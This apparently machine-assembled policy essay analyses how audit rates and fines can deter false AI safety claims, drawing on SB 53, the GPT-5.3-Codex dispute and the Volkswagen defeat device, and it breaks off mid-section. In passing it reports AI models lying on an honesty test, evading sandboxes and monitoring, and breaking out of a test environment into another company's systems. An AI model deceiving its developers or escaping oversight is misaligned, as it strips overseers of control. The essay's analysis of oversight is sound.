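# Setting audit rates and penalties to deter false AI safety claims

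## Safety claims and when a false one pays

A false AI safety claim is an untrue statement by an AI developer about how it keeps its systems safe. Governments, customers and insurers have little besides the developer's own claims to judge safety by, because the developer runs the tests, keeps the records and writes the summary. A regulator can deter false claims mainly by auditing developers and penalizing those caught making them. The economics of law enforcement offers a way to work out how much auditing is enough and how large the penalties need to be.

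The developers in question build frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper defines frontier developers as companies that train such systems or significantly extend what they can do. Many of these companies publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 all have one, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's behaviour and risks and often the tests behind that description.

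### Process claims and output claims

Some sentences in these documents are output claims, meaning they describe how a model behaves. A typical, hypothetical example is "The model refuses 98% of requests for help with making a nerve agent." Anyone with access to the model can test this claim by sending a few hundred such requests and counting the refusals.

A process claim is a statement about what the developer did internally, such as running an evaluation or following its framework. For example, Microsoft writes that its framework is "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". Questioning a Microsoft model cannot show whether an internal auditor reviewed anything. It is also hard to say what would make the statement false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes it, finds it unclear whether the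 auditors review AI risks and controls or only check that staff followed procedure.

Process claims are hard to check from outside because the evidence stays inside the company. Users can't tell whether a model was tested for weeks or released with no testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon would also help anyone trying to build one. A checker therefore needs extensive access inside the company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how an outside body could confirm that a developer is following its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The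 body would have to know the model's architecture, its training data, the evaluation sets and the classifiers that filter its outputs, and the method would work only with technology that doesn't exist yet.

Better testing of models won't solve this by itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying model properties and making audits verifiable as separate open problems. Auditors with inside access face limits too. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, but in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. So for now, a determined liar has some chance of getting past even a good auditor.

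Developers have volunteered only limited outside checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found almost no internal audit in the frameworks it scored. G42 promised yearly external audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic, under its policy at the time, promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its procedures. The paper marks Anthropic down for that limit because such a review doesn't show whether the procedures reduce risk. That criticism is fair as a point about safety, but a review of procedure is the right way to test a process claim, since it checks whether the company did what it said.

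### When lying is profitable

Brundage and colleagues find a motive for false claims about testing in ordinary business pressures, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that the motive for departing from a stated safety case may not be immediately obvious. The company racing to release a model also decides whether it is safe to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues add that careful developers pay for safety work, while careless ones "can make similar claims at lower expense". Without audits or penalties, a claim about process is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false.

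The standard model of how a penalty affects such a calculation comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. The model explains offending by differences in people's costs and benefits, without assuming that offenders have a special psychology. Becker meant it to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it also applies to a company's false statement.

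Take a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome and is indifferent to how widely outcomes vary around it. If it lies, it collects a gain G. With probability p it also pays a fine F. Its average result from lying is G − p × F, and its result from doing what it claims is zero by comparison. The firm therefore lies when

G > p × F.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To deter the lie, a regulator must make the expected penalty at least G.

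An invented developer had a turnover of $20 billion last year, but it has grown fast and its current run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) is $60 billion. It has publicly promised a 20-day evaluation before each release. Its new model is finished and would bring in $10 million a day in profit. If the developer skips the evaluation, releases at once and announces that the evaluation took place, it gains 20 days of profit, so G = $200 million. This figure assumes that an honest developer would lose those 20 days of profit, though some of it might only arrive later, and it ignores the cost of the evaluation. The false claim therefore pays if $200 million > p × F.

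The inequality assumes that a firm that gets caught pays the fine but keeps the gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses a similar condition in which a caught liar also loses the gain. In the notation used here, and leaving out the paper's terms for the cost of producing an explanation, lying is then profitable only if (1 − p) × G > p × F. A court can produce the same effect through disgorgement, an order to give up the profit from a violation, separate from any fine. The paper's experiment had two AI agents play a trader and a risk manager, so it is not evidence about how companies behave, but the algebra still applies.

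The fine could also be compared with the harm to everyone else instead of the developer's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) start from harm in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the field for an economics dictionary. If the probability of punishment is fixed, their basic fine is the harm divided by that probability. The expected fine then equals the harm, so only people who gain more than they damage go ahead, which is the outcome society wants. This rule is hard to apply to false safety claims because a skipped evaluation does no harm in most cases and might do an enormous amount in a few, so nobody can reliably estimate the average. An accountant can estimate the profit from an early release. There is also little reason to allow for worthwhile lies, since a developer with a good reason to release early can do so and say so. Becker's own analysis supports deterring every offence of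 a kind that always does more harm than good. If catching and punishing offenders cost nothing, the best policy for such offences would be a penalty high enough to stop them all.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that because enforcement costs money, the best policy tolerates some offences. They argue that the last few offenders gain about as much as the harm they cause, so letting them off does society almost no net harm and saves money on inspectors. This probably doesn't describe a developer that hides that it hasn't run a test for catastrophic risk.

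### How the punishment probability is built

A false claim leads to a penalty only after several things have happened, and each has its own probability.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gain | What the developer earns or saves by making a false claim instead of doing what it claims |
| F | Fine | The money penalty for a false claim, once proved |
| a | Audit rate | The chance that an auditor examines a given claim |
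| d | Catch rate | The chance that an audit of a false claim discovers that it is false |
| r | Other discovery | The chance that a false claim comes to light without an audit, through an incident, an employee or an outside watchdog |
| s | Sanction rate | The chance that a discovered false claim ends in proof and a penalty |
| p | Punishment probability | The overall chance that a false claim ends in a penalty |

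Start with the audit. It happens with probability a and succeeds with probability d, so it exposes the lie with probability a × d and fails to with probability 1 − a × d. The other routes fail with probability 1 − r. The lie stays hidden only if both fail, which has probability (1 − a × d) × (1 − r). Subtract that from 1 to get the chance that somebody finds out, and multiply by the chance that finding out leads to a penalty:

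p = s × [1 − (1 − a × d) × (1 − r)].

The values in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose half of all claims are audited (a = 0.5) and audits catch 60% of the false claims they examine (d = 0.6), so audits expose 30% of all false claims. Suppose other routes expose 20% (r = 0.2). The chance that a false claim is discovered is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. This is less than 50% because some false claims would be exposed both ways and count only once. If half of discovered false claims are penalized (s = 0.5), the chance of a penalty, p, is 22%. Even if every claim were audited and the auditor never missed a false one, p would rise only to 50%, because half of discovered false claims would still go unpenalized.

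The formula assumes that audits and other routes to discovery are independent, but they may not be. An employee who would have gone to the press might talk to the auditor instead. The two routes would then tend to expose the same lies, and the true p would be lower than the formula gives. An employee's tip might also trigger an audit that would not otherwise have happened, which would raise p.

### High fines and few audits

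Only the product p × F matters to a risk-neutral firm's decision, so a regulator can trade one factor against the other. A 10% chance of a $50 million fine deters as much as a 1% chance of a $500 million fine, because the expected penalty is $5 million in both cases. The 10% chance costs more to enforce, since raising p takes more inspectors, lawyers and court time, while a fine, apart from the cost of collecting it, only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral and the punishment is a fine, society loses least when p is close to zero and F is high enough to make up for it. Polinsky and Shavell similarly showed that whenever the fine is below the highest possible level, a regulator can raise it to that level, cut the probability in proportion, and save money on enforcement with the same deterrence.

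Becker thought that governments had long been tempted by this approach. English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught rather few offenders. He suggested that they did so to save money, because police and judges show up in the budget, while harsher sentences seem to cost nothing.

Relying on high fines rather than frequent audits appeals to AI regulators because few auditors can examine a frontier developer, while legislators can easily raise a fine. But the case for doing so depends on conditions that real enforcement doesn't meet, and most of the differences are reasons to audit more.

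The simplest limit on the fine F is the statutory cap, which may be a fixed sum or a share of turnover. Once F reaches the cap, the audit rate p must be at least G, the gain from a false claim, divided by the cap. If G is bigger than the cap, no audit rate is high enough, because the liar would still profit even if punishment were certain.

A company's assets also cap the effective fine, because raising a fine beyond what the company can pay adds no deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell give this as one reason the law imprisons offenders who are hard to catch and have little money. It is also a reason to punish the false claim itself rather than wait for a disaster. They compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it for a spill. The expected harm from the tank is smaller than the harm from a spill, so the fine can be smaller too, and the company is more likely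 to be able to pay it. A developer probably couldn't pay for the damage if its untested model caused a catastrophe, but it may be able to pay a fine based on what it gained from the lie.

Setting a fine very high can also make it less likely to be imposed. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe. In that case s falls as F rises, so their product grows more slowly than F, or stops growing. Polinsky and Shavell add that people object to sanctions out of proportion to the offence, and that shareholders and customers who had no part in the offence bear some of a company's fine. If fairness limits F, maintaining the same deterrence requires a higher p.

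Deterrence weakens both when liars escape a fine and when honest firms are fined by mistake. The formula already accounts for the first error through s. The second is less obvious, but it matters because deterrence depends on how much lying raises the risk of a fine. Suppose that liars face a 20% chance of a fine and honest developers a 5% chance. The effective probability is 15%, so the fine has to be a third higher to deter the same lie than if honest developers faced no risk. This should worry anyone drafting a law about process claims, because developers word them loosely. Microsoft's sentence about internal audit, for example, could be true on one reading and false on another.

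Setting every fine at the maximum also creates a problem, because a developer that has already told a small lie, such as overstating how many outside experts it consulted, then risks nothing extra by telling a large one. Polinsky and Shavell's remedy, which they call marginal deterrence, is to punish worse violations more heavily, so lesser ones must get less than the maximum. They acknowledge that fines for the lesser violations may then be too low to deter them.

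Attitudes to risk matter because few decision-makers are exactly risk-neutral. If a firm dislikes risk, a rare but huge fine deters it more than a frequent small one with the same average, which strengthens the deterrence case for high F and low p. If it likes risk, the frequent small fine deters it more. Becker cited estimates from US data on seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a bigger effect on crime than the length of the sentence, which in his model implies that the offenders liked risk. But burglars and car thieves are a poor guide to how a board of directors treats risk. A company that stakes its future on its next model may have some taste for risk, but that is a guess.

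A developer acts on the p it believes in and the penalty it expects to end up paying. Offenders often settle before trial because they prefer the settlement to the sanction they would otherwise expect, so settlements weaken deterrence unless the starting penalty is raised to allow for them. Polinsky and Shavell observe that an authority may pay for more enforcement some time before anyone's belief about p changes, and that some authorities keep the probability secret in the hope that people will overestimate it. A low audit rate probably wouldn't stay secret for long among frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and each employs lawyers who follow every case.

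## Defining the offence: when a safety statement counts as false

The law has to define a false safety claim before a regulator can fine a developer for making one. A narrow definition lets developers mislead people legally, while a broad one exposes honest developers to fines for ordinary mistakes. Their lawyers will then tell them to publish as little as possible.

### Cheap talk and lying costs

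*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, sets out the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows a fact that a receiver doesn't. The sender picks a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The choice of message doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. Their interests overlap, but the sender wants the receiver to act as if the fact were a little more favourable than it is.

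Suppose a developer's testing is rated from 0 (none) to 1 (exhaustive), every rating is equally likely, and only the developer knows its rating. A regulator wants to give the developer exactly as much freedom as the rating deserves, while the developer wants 0.1 more than that. If the regulator believed exact ratings, a developer at 0.5 would report 0.6. But developers can still report truthfully if they use only two terms, "limited" for ratings below 0.3 and "thorough" for ratings above it. The regulator then grants freedom equal to the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Developers below 0.3 therefore do better by saying "limited" and those above it do better by saying "thorough", so none of them has a reason to lie.

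Crawford and Sobel's result implies that this conflict of interest allows a vocabulary of at most two words. If the developer wanted 0.25 more than it deserved, the regulator could learn nothing from any set of words. Safety documents may therefore be vague because of this conflict, even when their writers could be more exact.

A yes-or-no claim such as "we ran the evaluation" is less informative. Every developer wants readers to believe it, whether or not it is true, so if false claims carry no penalty, every developer will make it and readers will learn nothing from it.

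*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who is worse off the further a message is from the truth, whether because of conscience, the effort of faking evidence or the risk of a penalty. Senders still exaggerate, and readers who expect this discount what they read. But senders with different facts tend to send different messages, so readers learn more than they would if lying did the sender no harm, and how much they learn depends on how much it harms the sender. At the top of the scale, though, senders can't exaggerate any further, so those with different facts all send the strongest message, however much lying harms them. A regulator should probably be most suspicious of the strongest claim available, such as "we completed every required test".

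A ban on false statements creates a lying cost. If courts make no mistakes, a developer that lies faces an expected penalty of p × F, and an honest one pays nothing.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects what a reader can believe. Suppose there are 200 developers and half of them did the testing they promised. The other 100 would gain from falsely claiming to have done it, and their gains are spread evenly from $0 to $400 million. The developers that did the testing always say so. With no penalty, the others all make the same claim, and 50% of the claims are true. An expected penalty of $100 million deters the 25 developers that would gain less than that, but the other 75 still lie, so 100 of the 175 claims are true, or 57%. At $300 million, only 25 lie, and 100 of the 125 claims are true, or 80%.

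| Expected penalty | Non-compliant developers that lie | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| $100 million | 75 of 100 | 57% |
| $200 million | 50 of 100 | 67% |
| $300 million | 25 of 100 | 80% |
| $400 million | 0 of 100 | 100% |

If E is the expected penalty in millions of dollars, the share of true claims is 400 / (800 − E). This share rises faster as E grows. The first $100 million adds 7 percentage points, while the last $100 million before full deterrence adds 20. Half the penalty needed for full deterrence therefore raises the share from 50% to only about 67%. The invented developer, which gains $200 million from lying, would lie if the expected penalty were $100 million and would tell the truth or keep quiet if it were $300 million.

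The example holds the gains from false claims fixed, which makes deterrence look easier. If customers pay more for claims they believe, false claims become more profitable as credibility improves. Mistaken fines would also lower the share of claims that are true, because some compliant developers would stop making claims.

### What California bans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, penalises some false safety statements. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, sets out two bans in section 22757.12(e). The first prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. The second prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented, or complied with, their own frontier AI frameworks.

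A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

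The first ban covers both output claims and process claims, but only if they concern catastrophic risk, so it would not normally cover a lie about testing a model for racial bias. The second covers only process claims, and which ones it covers depends on what the developer put in its framework. If the invented developer's framework contains the 20-day evaluation, announcing an evaluation that never happened breaks the second ban. If the evaluation was a test for catastrophic risk, the announcement also breaks the first. Neither ban is limited to published documents, so a lie in an interview or a confidential filing would presumably count.

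The penalty clause, section 22757.15, is narrower than the first ban. It authorizes a civil penalty against a large frontier developer that makes a forbidden statement, but doesn't mention smaller ones. A small company that trains a frontier model and lies about its risks has broken the law, but the Attorney General can't seek a fine under this clause, so F in the formula is zero. The act leaves other laws in place, so the company might still face a consumer-protection claim. The gap may matter more as computing gets cheaper, because a company could then pass the training threshold with less revenue.

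SB 53 does not define "materially". In American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a court might borrow that test. It would then have to decide whose judgment counts, because a customer, an insurer and a safety researcher read a system card for different reasons. Whichever reader the court chose, a false report that the evaluation ran for 20 days might be immaterial if it ran for 19, but would almost certainly be material if it never ran.

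The word "misleading" extends the ban to true statements that create a false impression. Suppose a developer's framework requires a 20-day evaluation, but the developer runs it for one day and writes, "We evaluated the model before release, as our framework requires." The first half of the sentence is accurate, but a reader who knows the framework would conclude that the test lasted 20 days.

The exception in section 22757.12(e)(2) protects a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who says an evaluation took place when she knows it didn't is not acting in good faith, however plausible her statement looks. If she sincerely believes it took place but never asked the team responsible, she is acting in good faith, but her statement may still be unreasonable. The reasonableness requirement matters in a large company, where the person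 who writes the announcement may know much less than the person who ran the test. Without it, a company could protect itself by keeping its spokespeople ignorant.

The exception also helps deterrence because it spares honest developers some of the mistaken fines that weaken deterrence. But the Attorney General may have to argue about what a company knew and how carefully it checked, which lowers s, the sanction rate. SB 53 doesn't settle who must prove good faith. A legislator who wanted a higher s could put that burden on the developer, since the developer holds the records.

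### How the legislature narrowed the bill

Earlier versions of SB 53 had a broader ban and more ways to enforce it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated September 11, 2025, lists the changes that legislators made in response to opponents, including the exception for good-faith, reasonable statements. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it.

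Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, so the act as passed sets no audit rate. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures, so developers now send confidential summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Both changes probably lower r, the chance that a lie comes to light without an audit. Legislators cut the maximum penalty to a tenth of its earlier level and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted some companies from the second ban.

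Each change is defensible on its own, and the good-faith exception has a strong defence, but together they reduced nearly every term in the expected penalty. The exception makes lies harder to prove. It would have weakened deterrence less if the audits had stayed, because an auditor's working papers are good evidence of what a developer knew. This suggests that legislators should recalculate p × F after every amendment, since a bill can keep its ban almost word for word while losing most of the ban's deterrent effect.

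### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Illinois and New York have worked from the same template. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, Illinois's SB 315 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, with a good-faith exception. The legislature sent the bill to the governor in June 2026. The firm says New York's amended RAISE Act shares California's core requirements, so its rule on false statements appears to be much the same in substance. Both acts take effect on January 1, 2027.

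The states differ more in the provisions around the ban. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, only Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. New York has neither audits nor whistleblower provisions. The same false statement could therefore be illegal in all three states but much more likely to be discovered in Illinois. If Illinois developers have to publish their audit reports, enforcers in the other two states could use them too, so the Illinois audits may also raise p there.

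In the European Union, by contrast, Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Including negligence has roughly the same effect as California's exception, because a provider that answers sincerely but carelessly can still be liable. The rule doesn't cover a false sentence in a blog post or a system card, though other European rules might.

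The European rule lets the regulator write the question. A developer choosing its own words can publish "we conducted extensive testing", which almost nothing would disprove. If the Commission asks for the start date, end date and results of a named evaluation, the developer has to give an answer that is either true or false. The rule also covers incomplete answers, so the developer can't simply leave out the awkward part. Questions like these would suit American enforcers too, since a precise answer is much easier to prove false than a vague one.

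### Silence and vague wording

In the population of 200 developers, those that the penalty deterred from lying made no claim at all. If every compliant developer makes the claim, a careful reader can infer that a silent developer didn't comply. But real readers often don't notice that a claim is missing, and a developer might have an innocent reason for leaving it out. A ban on false claims therefore works better if developers must also state whether they comply.

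SB 53 creates such a duty for large developers. They must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how they define risk thresholds, what they do when a model crosses one and how they use outside evaluators. By the time they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how third parties were involved and the other steps they took under the framework. They may redact some information, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Smaller frontier developers have to publish little more than basic product information, such as release dates and supported languages, so they can still say nothing about safety.

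Large developers must also follow their frameworks, and breaking one is a violation even if the developer never lies about it. A promise made sincerely and broken later isn't a false statement, so this duty covers cases that a ban on false statements would miss. If the invented developer skips its 20-day evaluation, it violates its framework whether it lies about the omission, admits it or leaves it out of the report. Lying about it or leaving it out adds a second violation.

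It could instead change the framework, which SB 53 allows. The developer then has 30 days to publish the new version and explain any material change. On a literal reading, the invented developer could drop the evaluation internally on launch day and tell the public afterwards. But it would mislead people if it claimed in the meantime to have followed the published version.

Vague wording is harder to deal with, because a developer can satisfy every one of these duties with a framework that commits it to very little. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the separate framework that Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 as thinner than its voluntary policy. Gallagher reports that the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. She argues that an auditor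 would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to follow. That is a watchdog's judgment of the company's motive, but whatever the motive, an auditor can only compare Anthropic's conduct with what the framework says.

Google's framework shows that a commitment can depend on one adjective. Google promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that Google had run further tests and found the update safe to launch. If Google ran those tests, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders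 couldn't tell whether it had.

Numerical limits prevent some disputes, but not all. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute became about which models the limit covered. A usable framework has to specify which models it covers, the threshold, what the developer will do, and by when.

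### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 depended on ambiguous wording. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out. It said it was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

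Five days after the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of deploying the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are for a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their work or otherwise acts against their intentions. Safeguards against human misuse, which OpenAI described at length in the card, are a separate requirement.

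The dispute is over the row for High cybersecurity capability in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The safeguards column requires misalignment protections "for large-scale internal deployment" and gives no further condition. The risk column describes two dangers: the model would let attackers automate more cyberattacks, and a model able to get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control over everything else. OpenAI introduced the second danger with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

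OpenAI held that the condition in the risk column also applies to the safeguards column. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could lead readers to think that High cyber capability alone triggered the safeguards. It said it had meant that the model must also have long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based this finding on proxy evaluations, which internal experts had confirmed, and said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

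Outside readers mostly rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. He is an informed reader but hardly neutral, since Encode co-sponsored SB 53. Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

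The Midas Project's reading fits the words better, though OpenAI's is possible. The safeguards column, where a reader would look for the requirement, doesn't make it depend on autonomy. In another table in the framework, the row on long-range autonomy already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any autonomous model with High capability in any tracked area, so the cybersecurity requirement would add little if it also depended on autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the other table lists only potential responses, while the cybersecurity row makes this one firm. Its reading also has some support in the risk column, where only the second of the two dangers involves a misaligned model, and it makes sense to require a safeguard only when the danger it addresses is present.

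OpenAI's defence would also require the model to lack long-range autonomy, and the evidence on this was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluation for this capability and relied on substitutes. The model completed 12 of 15 exercises in simulated computer networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of cybersecurity analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular. The spokesperson's phrase "did not demonstrate" is consistent with this evidence, but it is weaker than a claim that the model lacked the capability, and a developer with no good test for a capability can often use it truthfully.

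SB 53 would split this into two legal questions, the first being whether OpenAI broke its framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a sincere misreading wouldn't excuse a failure to comply. A court would have to decide what the framework required. If it agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI would have to show that it had the safeguards anyway. That would be difficult, because OpenAI wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI might still dispute what counts as "large-scale" deployment.

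OpenAI is in a stronger position on the other question, whether it made a false or misleading statement about its compliance. The sentence about activating safeguards might mislead someone who read only the introduction, but OpenAI disclosed its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring in the same document. That disclosure is evidence of good faith, though a court could still find the interpretation unreasonable. A law that banned lying without also requiring compliance would therefore probably have missed this case.

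It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. In February, Nolan described its commitments as binding under California law. In July, Nolan (2026) called the framework a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. These descriptions can be only partly reconciled, because SB 53 lets a developer decide what its framework contains but requires it to follow the framework it publishes under the act. Whether the Preparedness Framework was binding depends on whether OpenAI adopted it as its framework under the act. A regulator could remove the doubt by requiring each developer to label its binding framework.

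At the time, a representative of California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan's July report mentions no official finding or penalty. By then the argument had moved to newer systems, after OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, cited this as clear long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident weakens any similar defence for the newer models, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

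Contract law has a partial remedy for disputes like this one. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it more clearly. A legislator could apply the same rule to frontier AI frameworks, so that when a commitment has two reasonable readings, the stricter one binds the developer until it publishes a correction. OpenAI noticed the problem before it released the model, so this rule would have required it to add the safeguards or publish a clearer framework first.

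## Estimating the chance that a false claim is found and punished

The punishment probability p depends on the audit rate a, the catch rate d, the rate of discovery by other means r and the sanction rate s. A legislature can set a, but it has to estimate d, r and s, and nobody seems to have measured any of them for AI developers. The best evidence comes from company accounts, car emissions and a short list of AI incidents.

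### Audit rate and catch rate

The audit rate, a, depends on how often the law requires audits and what share of a developer's claims each audit checks. California's SB 53 requires no audits, so a is zero. Illinois will require one a year from 2028. A large developer might make several hundred statements about its procedures in a year, and if the auditor has time to check a fifth of them, a is 0.2 for a typical claim.

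The catch rate depends on what the auditor can see. The invented developer claims that it ran a 20-day evaluation. An auditor who interviews the safety team and reads its report may get the same false account from both. An auditor with the computing logs can check whether the evaluation ran and for how long, although a determined developer could forge the logs or run something trivial for 20 days. Brundage and colleagues judged that the audits best able to rule out deception aren't feasible yet, so d is probably well below 1 against such a developer.

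The formula uses a and d only as the product a × d, so audits can expose at most a share d of false claims, even if auditors examine every claim. Suppose r = 0.1 and s = 0.5, which makes p 5% without audits. If auditors examine every claim but catch only 5% of the false ones, p rises to 7.25%. If they examine a quarter of the claims and catch 60% of the false ones they examine, p rises to 11.75%.

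Repeating a weak audit may not help much. Auditors usually miss a lie for a reason, such as relying on records that the developer writes, and another audit that relies on the same records will probably miss it too. So if each audit has a 30% chance of exposing a lie, the chance that at least one of three audits exposes it is probably lower than the 66% it would be if the audits were independent.

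### Volkswagen's emissions tests

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software designed to cheat on federal emissions tests. The software detected when a car was being tested and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. Every model had to pass the official test, so a was 1, but d was close to 0 because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test looked like.

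The people who noticed the discrepancy weren't looking for fraud. According to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, invited bids in November 2012 to test diesel cars sold in the United States. It wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. CAFEE tested three cars in the laboratory and on the road between March and May 2013, and submitted its final report in May 2014. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software only after this work had raised questions.

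The regulators took another 16 months to act. Volkswagen kept blaming "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions", according to an EPA letter quoted by LA Weekly. In December 2014, the company agreed to recall 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem (Autoblog, 2015). A spokesman for California's air regulator told ABC News that Volkswagen offered a new explanation at each meeting, while the regulator's laboratory kept getting the same result. Volkswagen engineers admitted to using the device on September 3, 2015, and the EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18.

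That notice covered only the 2.0-litre cars. In November the EPA issued another for some 3.0-litre models from 2014 onwards, and Volkswagen then told the agency that all its 3.0-litre diesels sold in the country since 2009 also had a device. So even after the scandal broke, regulators needed the company's help to learn how big it was.

The official test therefore missed the deception for about six years, until outsiders exposed it, a route that r covers. They could do so because anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust on the road. An outsider who doubts that an AI developer ran an evaluation has nothing comparable to measure, so r is probably lower for process claims than it was for Volkswagen's. An auditor can at least avoid the EPA's mistake of using a predictable test by choosing which evaluations to examine and when. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced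 that it would screen for defeat devices.

### How much corporate fraud comes to light

To estimate a detection rate, a regulator needs to know about frauds that were never found as well as those that were, such as Volkswagen's. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment.

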